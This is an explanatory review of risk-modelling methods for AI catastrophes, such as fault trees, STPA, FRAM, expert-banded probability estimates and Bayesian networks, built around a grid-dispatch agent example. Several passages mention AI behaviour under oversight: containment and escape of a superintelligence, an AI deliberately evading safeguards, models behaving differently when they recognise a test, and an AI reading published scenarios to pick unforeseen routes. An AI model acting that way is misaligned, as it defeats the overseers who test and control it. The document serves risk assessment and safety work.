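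To show how people might reduce the risk, Barrett and Baum borrow from *influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect a decision to the events it could affect. They include five interventions:

- review boards for risky research;
- support for safety research;
- enhancement of human abilities;
- confinement of the AI;
- the use of some AIs to restrain others.

Each intervention has a separate arrow to every event it influences, because its effect may differ from one event to another. For instance, a review board might have more influence over a large project to imitate parts of the brain than over an AI that emerges from a network already in use, such as the internet.

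Barrett and Baum meant the model to help people communicate about the risk and decide how to reduce it. It could show researchers and governments what might happen, where the main uncertainties are, which early signs to monitor and which interventions might help. They let each event be only true or false, without a probability, because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. They left those estimates to future work. With them, the model could support forecasts and comparisons between interventions.

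Barrett and Baum were also unsure about two of the gates, which they labelled "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe. One of these gates joins the failures of four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI. If any one measure is enough for safety, all four must fail before the goals become unsafe, which is an AND gate. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. If each measure has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the AND gate gives a 0.16 percent chance of unsafe goals and the OR gate gives 59 percent, about 370 times as much. Finding out which gate is right would matter far more than better estimates for the four measures.

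Containment has a similar problem, though here the paper doesn't mark any uncertainty. It first says that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. It then says that containment fails if a takeoff happens *and* the superintelligence escapes. If each failure independently has a 10 percent chance, the first version gives a 19 percent chance that containment fails, and the second gives 1 percent. The second fits the scenario better, since a superintelligence that stays contained has not gained power over the world. Anyone adding numbers to the model would have to settle this first.

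The tree stops too early for analyzing infrastructure. Its last step is that the AI uses its power to cause a catastrophe, and it has no branches for how the AI might do this through electricity, water or anything else. The tree can help a government think about AI research, but a utility would need another tree to find the barriers it controls.

### What the trees assume

Both kinds of tree are most useful when people know which outcome they want to prevent and can tell clearly whether it has happened. A fault tree treats every event as a yes or no, so in the example an outage of 73 hours counts and one of 71 hours does not, although their effects would be almost the same. The slow loss of skills and spare capacity is even harder to include, because there may be no date on which a barrier stopped working.

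Analysts also need to know the possible failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement suits reactors, whose parts and operating limits are well understood, but fits AI poorly. A language model can be used for almost anything, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also finds no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. Results are therefore hard to compare when two groups study the same danger with different diagrams.

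The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. In the example, the intruder's route has a probability of 0.0005 only if reaching the control network doesn't make the safety limits more likely to fail. If the limits take their settings from that network, E could rise from 0.1 to as much as 1, and the total chance of a long outage from 0.00054 to 0.00504, more than nine times as high. The tree would look the same in both cases. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, partly because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Checking every pair of events soon becomes a lot of work, since the six events in the example already form 15 pairs.

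A fault tree can include a common-mode failure if the analyst knows about it. Suppose one contractor maintains both the automatic protection and the safety limits, and has a 1 percent chance of leaving both wrongly set. The analyst can add this mistake as a new basic event on both routes, which creates two more cut sets and raises the total to about 0.00061. NASA warns that the mistake must have the same name wherever it appears. If it has two names, the calculation can treat one failure as two independent ones and make the system look safer than it is.

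Two other standard simplifications leave out things that matter for AI. The first leaves out feedback. If power and telephone failures can prolong each other, an ordinary fault tree becomes circular. NASA's usual solution is to cut the loop and count only the failures that begin inside each system. This makes the calculation possible, but it removes the process by which two services can worsen each other's failures. NASA also describes special gates that can handle such dependence, though they make the calculation more complicated.

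The second simplification concerns *errors of commission*, in which a person does something wrong instead of failing to do something right. NASA advises analysts not to include them because the range of possible wrong actions is almost unlimited. The range of unsafe advice an AI assistant could give is similarly wide. The example avoids this problem by treating all unsafe advice as one event, A, but advice to disconnect a line and advice to ignore an alarm might face different barriers. Splitting A would make the tree more realistic, but the company would then need a probability for each kind of advice.

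The hardest assumption to check is that the tree is complete. A fault tree includes only the causes that the analyst considers realistic, and researchers have run experiments on how many branches people leave out. The NRC's handbook gives the example of an analyst who studies failures with a probability of one in 1,000 and ignores everything at one in 10,000. Adding backups can cut the probability of the studied failures to one in a million, but the ignored failures keep the total risk at one in 10,000 or higher. The handbook concludes that an absurdly low result means the system will fail "in a way not considered". NASA's rule of thumb is that a probability of one in a billion or less generally shows that the analyst has missed the more likely routes to failure.

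The figure of 0.00054 is not nearly that low, but it is still incomplete. One of NASA's checks is whether the tree includes failures that have actually happened. The example tree would fail this check because the Iberian blackout began with a rise in voltage, and neither route in the example does. The tree also leaves out storms and ordinary equipment faults. The figure is therefore the chance of a long outage through two particular routes involving AI, and the region's total chance is higher. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that the results of many current AI risk models may be only lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a company compare the routes it knows about, but it can't show that the grid is safe enough.

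## What do methods based on control add?

Analysts usually build fault trees from things that go wrong, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. But accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, which worked as intended.

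Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods miss such accidents because they divide a system into parts, study each part separately and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback. These assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical equipment, but software lets parts interact in many more ways.

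The criticism applies more to how people build trees than to what a tree can contain. An analyst could add "anti-theft device disables cars on ferry" as a basic event, but would have to think of it first, and a search for parts that might fail is unlikely to reveal it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts instead with how a system is controlled. The analyst asks who or what gives commands, what information those commands depend on, and whether they keep the system within safe limits. STPA treats failed parts as one of several reasons control might be inadequate.

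### STPA on a power dispatcher

Suppose the grid company from the previous section replaces its assistant with an AI agent that dispatches power itself. As demand changes, the agent adjusts how much power stations produce, without waiting for an operator to approve each command.

STPA begins with the losses that the company wants to prevent, such as deaths, a regional blackout and damaged equipment. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions and that the company has some power to prevent. This meaning is narrower than in the first section, where the hazard was the AI system's control of the pumps. For the dispatcher, one hazard is that supply and demand are out of balance, and another is that a line is carrying more power than it safely can. A heatwave isn't a hazard in this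 sense, because the company can't prevent it. "The agent crashes" isn't one either, because it describes a cause inside one component. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that no line may carry more than its limit. If that constraint is violated, a further one requires the company to detect the overloaded line and reduce the load before the line disconnects.

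The second step is to draw the *control structure*, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In the example, control-room operators set the agent's limits and can suspend it, and the agent commands the power stations. Readings from the stations and lines go back to the agent, which sends summaries and alarms to the operators. Even this simple drawing can expose a weakness. If the operators learn about the grid only through the agent, they depend on it as the water company's operator depended on the forecast.

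In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each command would create a hazard. The table shows this step for one command, an order to raise output at the region's western power station.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Demand is rising, but the agent does not order more output | Supply falls short of demand |
| Given | The agent orders more output when the lines from the station are already full | A line carries too much power |
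| Mistimed | The agent orders more output 20 minutes after demand began to rise | Supply falls short of demand |
| Held for the wrong length of time | The agent keeps raising output after demand has levelled off | Supply exceeds demand |

Leveson and Thomas say these four types cover every possible case. A command for the wrong amount of power, for instance, belongs under "given". Every entry has to include the circumstances, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) gives the example of a driverless vehicle whose normal speed of 30 kilometres an hour becomes unsafe when the road is slippery.

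### A correct command on old information

The fourth step is to work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The controller might break down, follow a bad rule or receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. Its *process model*, the picture of the system on which it bases its commands, might also be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) calls this picture the controller's "beliefs" and gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer registers a landing while the craft is still in the air. The handbook describes such a case, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a false landing signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the legs would produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

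The dispatch agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the western station sends 600 megawatts to the region over two lines, each with a limit of 650 megawatts. At 14:00, a crew disconnects one line for planned repairs, and the other carries all 600 megawatts. Readings from that part of the grid can arrive up to five minutes late, as the contract with the communications supplier allows. At 14:03, demand rises and the agent orders another 100 megawatts from the station. Its data still show both lines in service, each at less than half its limit, so it gives an order that would have been safe before the repairs began. The remaining line now carries 700 megawatts, and its protection equipment disconnects it. The region loses more power than its other stations can replace and blacks out.

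Nothing in this scenario failed. The meters were accurate, the readings arrived within the agreed time, the station carried out its order, and the automatic protection worked, which cut off the region. The fault tree in the previous section does not include such an outage, because its route through the AI assistant requires the automatic protection to fail.

The analyst can now write more specific constraints:

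- The agent must not raise output on the basis of readings more than 30 seconds old.
- If newer readings do not arrive, the agent must hold output steady and alert an operator.
- Crews must not disconnect a line until the agent's data include the change.
- Output must stay within what the connected lines can carry, whatever the agent orders.

The second constraint can cause the first hazard in the table, because supply will fall short if demand keeps rising while the agent holds output steady. The operator therefore needs another way to raise output. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as iterative, and repeating it is useful here because a new safeguard can also give or withhold commands at the wrong time.

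The last constraint is probably the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent's data. It also leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. The company could write all four into its contract before buying an agent, and Leveson and Thomas consider this early use one of STPA's main advantages. To cover security, the analyst also asks whether somebody could cause the same scenario deliberately. A limit on the age of readings would help against an attacker who delayed them but not one who falsified them.

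*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to find ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. It notes that an AI, like the dispatcher in the example, can both control a process and need to be controlled by people. But its framework covers a simple control loop and does not fully address groups of agents or AI that changes its own training. The example has only one agent. If three companies' agents dispatched power in the same region, the analyst would also have to examine how their commands combine, and might find that no single controller is responsible for the total.

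### Danger in ordinary variation

Sometimes no single command is clearly unsafe, and the danger comes from several people and machines each performing slightly worse than usual. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is meant for this situation. The analyst divides the work into *functions*, which are activities such as forecasting demand or repairing lines. Each function has up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses, what regulates it and what time limits apply. Variation in one function can affect any other function that depends on what it produces.

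In the dispatch example, suppose readings usually arrive after one minute but sometimes take four. Repair crews usually disconnect a line at the agreed time but sometimes start ten minutes early. Operators review the agent's plan every five minutes, or every fifteen on a busy shift. The company accepts this variation, and on most days it does no harm. But if a late reading, an early crew and a busy shift coincide, the agent could overload a line before anyone notices that its data are out of date.

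A heatwave could easily bring all three together by slowing the communications network, making crews start early to avoid the afternoon heat and keeping operators busy. FRAM helps the analyst find the connections and look for pressures that push several activities in the same direction, but it does not estimate how often all three would occur together.

The method depends on watching how people actually work. The company's written procedures would show every crew starting on time.

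### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA, FRAM and a related method to an imaginary company that develops advanced AI and uses an AI coding agent internally. Such an agent may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure. The researchers based the company on public documents, so their findings don't describe any particular developer. They decided against fault trees and event trees because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event.

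The related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks a description of how an organisation is supposed to work for missing duties, commands and feedback. The researchers compiled this description from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about technical safeguards but often did not identify who sets the policies behind them. The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

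For STPA, the researchers drew a control structure with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the AI agent itself. The unsafe control action they discuss most fully is an order to stop the agent that comes after the agent has done harm. Like the power dispatcher's command, the order would have been right a few minutes earlier. It could be late because information reached the safety team slowly or because the company took too long to decide.

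FRAM produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken through ordinary work. In one, staff make many small, individually reasonable adjustments over several months that together reduce the margin for error. In another, the company upgrades its model, and safeguards suited to the old version no longer fit the new one. The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

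Carlucci and colleagues caution that a duty with no named owner in public documents may well have one inside the company. They had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any of the patterns occurs. They also applied FRAM to published descriptions, although it is designed for observed work. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, which may have influenced what they considered. They expect that other analysts would produce different results from the same documents.

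A more basic limit for AI is that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI system that deliberately evades its safeguards. The researchers also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because it is untrue of AI agents.

Although the study is about AI developers, utilities could ask some of the same questions. The grid company probably knows who can give its dispatch agent more authority, but it should also know who can revoke that authority overnight. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report operational figures, such as response times to alerts and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The grid company could keep similar records for its dispatch agent.

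### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson developed STPA and Thomas co-wrote its handbook, so neither is neutral, and other researchers' results are less one-sided.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. FMEA found 21 hazards, and STPA found 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards, and eight did not. The paper counts nine hazards that only STPA found, but its detailed comparison shows 11, because two broad STPA hazards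 each matched two narrower FMEA ones.

The eight that STPA missed are more surprising, because they contradict the claim that it finds everything the older methods do. Two of them were failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, the sort of handover between machine and person that a method based on control ought to find. The FMEA analyst scored each of these two at 80 out of a possible 125, by multiplying ratings for severity, probability and detectability.

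For the hazards that both methods found, STPA explained the causes in more detail and more often included communication problems such as delays. But only one person applied each method, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the analyst. The STPA analyst had at most five years of relevant experience, while the FMEA analyst had about twenty. The braking system also involved little human input, and neither method found any hazards from human error.

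In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had more people apply each method. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method (STPA, FMEA or fault trees) for each system.

| Method | Share of safety requirements listed | Share of types of requirement covered | Average time |
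|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements. However, the figures in the first column add up to 100 percent, which suggests they are shares of everything the groups wrote down, with duplicates counted separately. If so, they show that STPA produced longer lists, but not how many of the real dangers it found. Coverage of different types is better evidence, and STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller on that measure. Each method also had only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

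*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, here over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions go wrong. Together, the comparisons support adding STPA to older methods more than replacing them with it. An analyst who finds the problem with old readings through STPA can add it to the fault tree as a new route to the outage, and FMEA might still find a worn switch that the STPA analyst overlooked.

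### Long lists and no built-in ranking

Berger wrote a shorter guide to STPA for VTT, a Finnish research centre, partly because the official handbook is almost 200 pages long and vague about how to identify loss scenarios. Berger advises beginners to choose a simple case, since even a narrow system can lead to a long analysis.

The power dispatcher shows how quickly the work grows. Suppose it can give 12 kinds of command, and the analyst considers each in five situations. With four types of unsafe control action, there are 240 combinations to check. If a quarter of them are unsafe, with four plausible causes each, the analyst ends up with 240 loss scenarios, including the case of the old readings. The list grows partly because STPA assumes the worst case. An unsafe command stays on it even if a safeguard would almost certainly catch the problem, whereas an event tree takes into account how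 likely the safeguard is to work.

A company can't fix 240 things at once, and basic STPA has no step for estimating which scenarios are most likely. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause. That would separate a blackout from a billing error, but it often leaves too many items at the top. In the braking system study, 16 of the 22 STPA hazards received the highest severity rating. Most of the dispatcher's scenarios would end in the same blackout.

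Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, because they lacked the necessary data on frequency and consequences. Berger offers an optional extension that adds a risk priority number, as FMEA does. For the dispatcher, the company could use its records to estimate how often readings arrive late while a crew is disconnecting a line. It would be much harder to estimate how often a new AI agent will give a bad command in untested conditions.

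## Can probabilities be put on the pathways?

Probabilistic risk assessment usually starts from records of past failures. The Reactor Safety Study could at least combine known failure rates for pumps and valves, but the grid company has no such rates for its AI dispatcher. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains that a modern neural network doesn't divide into components whose failure rates an engineer could look up. Its behaviour can also change whenever the developer retrains it or releases a new version, so last year's failure records may not apply to the current system.

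Even a system that never changes takes a long time to build a useful record. If the dispatcher runs for 1,000 days without giving an unsafe command, a true rate of about one unsafe command a year still can't be ruled out at 95 percent confidence. But a government worried about regional blackouts wants to know about errors that might happen once in a century.

Records from other organisations are of limited help. Jackson and colleagues report that incident databases often omit what the AI contributed, and that developers tend to publicise successes more than failures. Sources also disagree widely about how much damage an incident did. To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, analysts need to know how often the same harm happens without AI, and that is becoming harder to measure as attackers and companies use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

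Test scores are easier to get, but they mostly show whether an AI model can do something. They are little help in estimating how often people will use it that way or what would happen if they did. Analysts therefore ask experts to fill the gaps, and the proposals below differ mainly in which questions the experts answer.

### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, asks for rough estimates about a wide range of dangers. Assessors consider four kinds of "aspect" of an AI system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could damage. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the grid company's original assistant, they might leave its skill and knowledge unchanged but imagine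 that it could switch lines itself, so that its bad advice would become a command carried out without an operator's involvement.

The assessors also look for harm from AI systems that may do a harmful task well or a useful task badly. Some of the worst cases combine the two. An AI dispatcher might be excellent at matching supply to demand but fail to account for a repair crew working on a line.

They trace each route in both directions and consider at every link how the danger might grow. For example, an error in one hospital's diagnostic system could become a common-mode failure if other hospitals adopt similar models.

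To estimate likelihood, assessors split the route into steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001. Test results can inform the estimate of a step's probability, but they don't settle it. Suppose testers get past a model's safety filter in 30 percent of attempts. An assessor has to start from 0.3 but can't simply adopt it, because real attackers may have more time or less skill than the testers. The assessor also has to explain any adjustment.

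The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands. The highest runs from even odds to one in ten, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Bands let assessors give an estimate without claiming to know whether a probability is 0.0010 or 0.0013, but they offer less protection against mistakes about how the system works. In the earlier outage tree, overlooking a single dependence made a long outage more than nine times as likely, which would be enough to move it from one tenfold band to the next.

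A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level that any scenario reached. This stops a long list of minor risks from hiding a serious one. But a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same overall result as a system with forty, so readers also need the accompanying chart that counts the scenarios. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework takes the highest well-justified estimate. This is cautious, but it means larger teams will tend to report higher risks. If each assessor independently has a 10 percent chance of placing a scenario one band too high, a team of five has a 41 percent chance that at least one does, though discussion may correct the mistake.

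The framework's tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when the paper was published. The paper acknowledges that two assessments of the same system may produce different figures, and that a thorough assessment may cost more than many organisations can afford.

### Multiplying through an attack

The French non-profit SaferAI has a narrower scope but goes into more detail, and it gives its results in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping the realistic combinations where they expected AI to help. In the two that concern critical infrastructure, a highly skilled group crosses from a facility's office network to its industrial one and sabotages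 it. One scenario involves a small facility and the other a large one, to explore whether AI would let the same attackers take on better-defended targets.

Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. They generally keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and they assume an attacker must succeed at all of them.

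An invented example shows how the multiplication works for an attack with four stages.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success at each stage | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a whole attempt succeeds | 0.0625 | 0.1296 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $12.5 million | $31.1 million |

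Modest help from AI at every stage can add up to a large effect. If AI raises the number of attempts by a fifth and the chance of success at each of four stages by a fifth, the expected damage becomes about two and a half times as large. Errors compound in the same way. If AI made no difference, but experts estimated that it raised each of those five quantities by a fifth, they would wrongly predict the same increase in damage.

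The researchers take the figures without AI mainly from incident data that predate its widespread use by attackers, and an expert reviews each model. For the figures with AI, they link each quantity to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts consider an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty and estimate how much it would help an attacker. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the yearly damage.

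Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their differences and estimated again. They varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 1. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The experts therefore agreed least about the most capable AI, which a map of catastrophic pathways most needs to cover.

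Expert panels are slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, which lowered the estimated total risk. Their answers also showed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI. Since only one scenario had a human panel, at least one of the two infrastructure models relies on simulated experts for its estimates of AI's effect, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

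In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the estimated risk, and AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. All four quantities contributed to the increase. Neither amateurs nor skilled groups consistently benefited more from AI. It helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though the effect varied a lot between scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could dispute particular values.

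Some of the inputs are now out of date. The best scores the paper cites are about 60 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, and AI agents have since taken over entire simulated networks. The estimates for AI that solves every task probably reflect current AI better. But the benchmark can't distinguish between models that solve every task, so the calculation will give them all the same risk.

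The infrastructure scenarios have two further problems. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI model understands industrial equipment. The risk models also express all harm in dollars for simplicity, so an attack that killed people would be measured only by its financial cost.

### How a test result changes an estimate

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. When new evidence arrives, the rules of probability determine how much every other estimate should change.

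Suppose the grid company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new dispatch agent has a hidden fault that appears only when the grid is under stress. A faulty agent would have a 5 percent chance of causing a blackout in a year, and a sound one 0.1 percent. The company tests the agent in a simulated heatwave. A faulty agent would fail this test 80 percent of the time, and a sound one 5 percent of the time.

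The probability that the agent is faulty and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that it is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the agent passes, the chance that it is faulty is therefore 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3 percent.

| Evidence | Chance that the agent is faulty | Chance of a blackout in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | 0.59% |
| It fails the test | 64% | 3.2% |
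| It passes the test | 2.3% | 0.21% |
| It passes, but a faulty agent would fail only 20% of the time | 8.6% | 0.52% |

The last row matters for AI because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised. If a faulty agent usually behaves well under test, a pass is almost no evidence that the agent is sound. The calculation is still correct, but it depends on how often the test catches a fault that nobody has yet seen, which is very hard to know.

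Some of the workshop paper's authors have separately proposed using such networks to enforce limits on risk. A regulator might require a company to suspend an agent if the yearly chance of a blackout exceeded 1 percent. In the example, the chance would exceed that limit if the agent failed the test and stay below it otherwise.

A network can also show why several steps of an attack might succeed together. Suppose each of four steps has a 50 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 6 percent chance of success. But the uncertainty may be about whether the AI is good at hacking in general. If its chance of success is equally likely to be 90 percent at every step or 10 percent at every step, each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the whole attack has about a 33 percent chance. Adding the AI's general ability to the network as a shared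 cause would account for this dependence between steps.

The extra detail requires many more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Few experts could give meaningful estimates for that many. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has the same difficulty representing feedback as an ordinary fault tree.

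### Estimating losses from events that have never happened

No calculation can include an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". It proposes a regular process for moving events from the last group into the second.

An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. Insurance underwriters who had no part in writing it then estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result and starts on another story. The most useful stories include at least one point where someone could have acted differently and prevented the loss, which is called a barrier in pathway mapping.

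The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers descriptions of hypothetical attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. This is a good precedent for estimating losses, since insurers know which buildings and workers they cover, but a weaker one for estimating likelihood, because in the Atlanta exercise the Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is.

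If a kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate still has some probability π of noticing the danger, and so will underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a $20 billion catastrophe expected once a century, the expected yearly loss is $200 million. An analyst with a one in four chance of noticing it would miss $150 million of that on average.

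Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate because nobody knows the true loss, so this formula doesn't show that the underwriters are right. If the underwriters' estimate of the frequency were ten times too high, an analyst who had never considered the event could be closer to the true loss.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to reduce that danger. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it plausible, while an underwriter can still decide that it will almost certainly never happen. This fails if the underwriters are just as alarmed. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to restrict AI without good reason, and they think this is more likely in the early rounds.

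The paper also warns that malicious people could learn from the stories if they are published. An AI system trying to evade control might read them too, and choose something that people had not imagined. The paper suggests keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. It is theoretical and gives no probabilities for AI catastrophes, so the process still needs a trial.

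### A forecast without a pathway

Public debate about AI risk often centres on a single probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Such a forecast shows how worried a well-informed person is, but a water company or a regulator cannot act on it.

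Two people can also agree on a forecast for different reasons. Suppose both put the chance of an AI-caused national blackout at 10 percent. One thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI system gets into the grid's controls and a 20 percent chance that the safety limits then fail. The other puts these chances at 20 percent and 50 percent. The first should want better protection against intrusion and the second should want better safety limits, but nobody could tell this from their forecasts alone.

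Unlike an estimate built from steps, a bare forecast can include routes that nobody has drawn. An estimate built from steps can also make a danger look smaller just because the analyst described it in more detail. If an analyst splits a pathway into nine steps and cautiously gives each an 80 percent chance, the combined probability is 13 percent, even if the same analyst would have given the whole pathway 50 percent. Neither figure is automatically better, but a large gap between them is a reason to check whether some of the steps are really alternatives, or whether success at one makes the next almost certain.

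### Checking the numbers

Nobody can check probability estimates for catastrophic AI failures against decades of records, as an insurer can with a flood model, and waiting until that becomes possible would defeat the purpose of the estimates. The 22 experts at the workshop, whose conclusions appeared in September 2026, considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field and didn't agree on a solution.

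Analysts can partly check a model by varying each input to see how much the result changes, which shows where better evidence would matter most. They can also test whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the figures. Either check can expose a fragile model, but a model can pass both and still be wrong.

Experiments on single steps provide better evidence. Researchers can give an AI model to one of two groups of beginners and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. If experts had predicted that AI would double the success rate but it rose by only a tenth, the analyst could correct that estimate. Such a trial can't show how many people would attempt a real attack.

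Participants also wanted analysts to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They generally thought that a new AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt a revision before the next scheduled review. This seems especially important for cyber risk, where much of the evidence in SaferAI's models became obsolete within a year.

Another suggestion was to build several models with different assumptions and compare or average their results, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between models is somewhat reassuring, although less so if they all rely on the same benchmarks and experts. Weather forecasters can see within days which model did best and give it more weight, but AI analysts cannot.

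### The dispute over false precision

Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data available. Using fifty inputs instead of five mainly gives a false sense of accuracy if most of the fifty are guesses. The participants preferred combining several weak sources of evidence into an estimate that is right to within a factor of about ten. Carpenter and colleagues raise the deeper problem that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

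There was also concern about using language models as experts, since they are the same kind of AI whose danger is being estimated. A capable model might even have reasons to understate the risk. But few human experts know both AI and a field such as power engineering well, and it is unclear whether skilled general forecasters could replace them on such technical questions.

Defenders of numbers reply that leaving them out is often worse. Jackson and colleagues review earlier research and find that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words, which makes it hard to use for deciding which protective measures should come first. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures let experts see exactly where they disagree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* makes a similar case for rough bands, as long as the reasoning always accompanies them.

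The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the defenders of these estimates also warn against trusting their exact figures. The practical danger is that people will repeat a number without its warnings, as happened with the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. A company that reports a yearly blackout risk of 0.05 percent should therefore give the range in the same sentence, along with the assumption that most affects the estimate.

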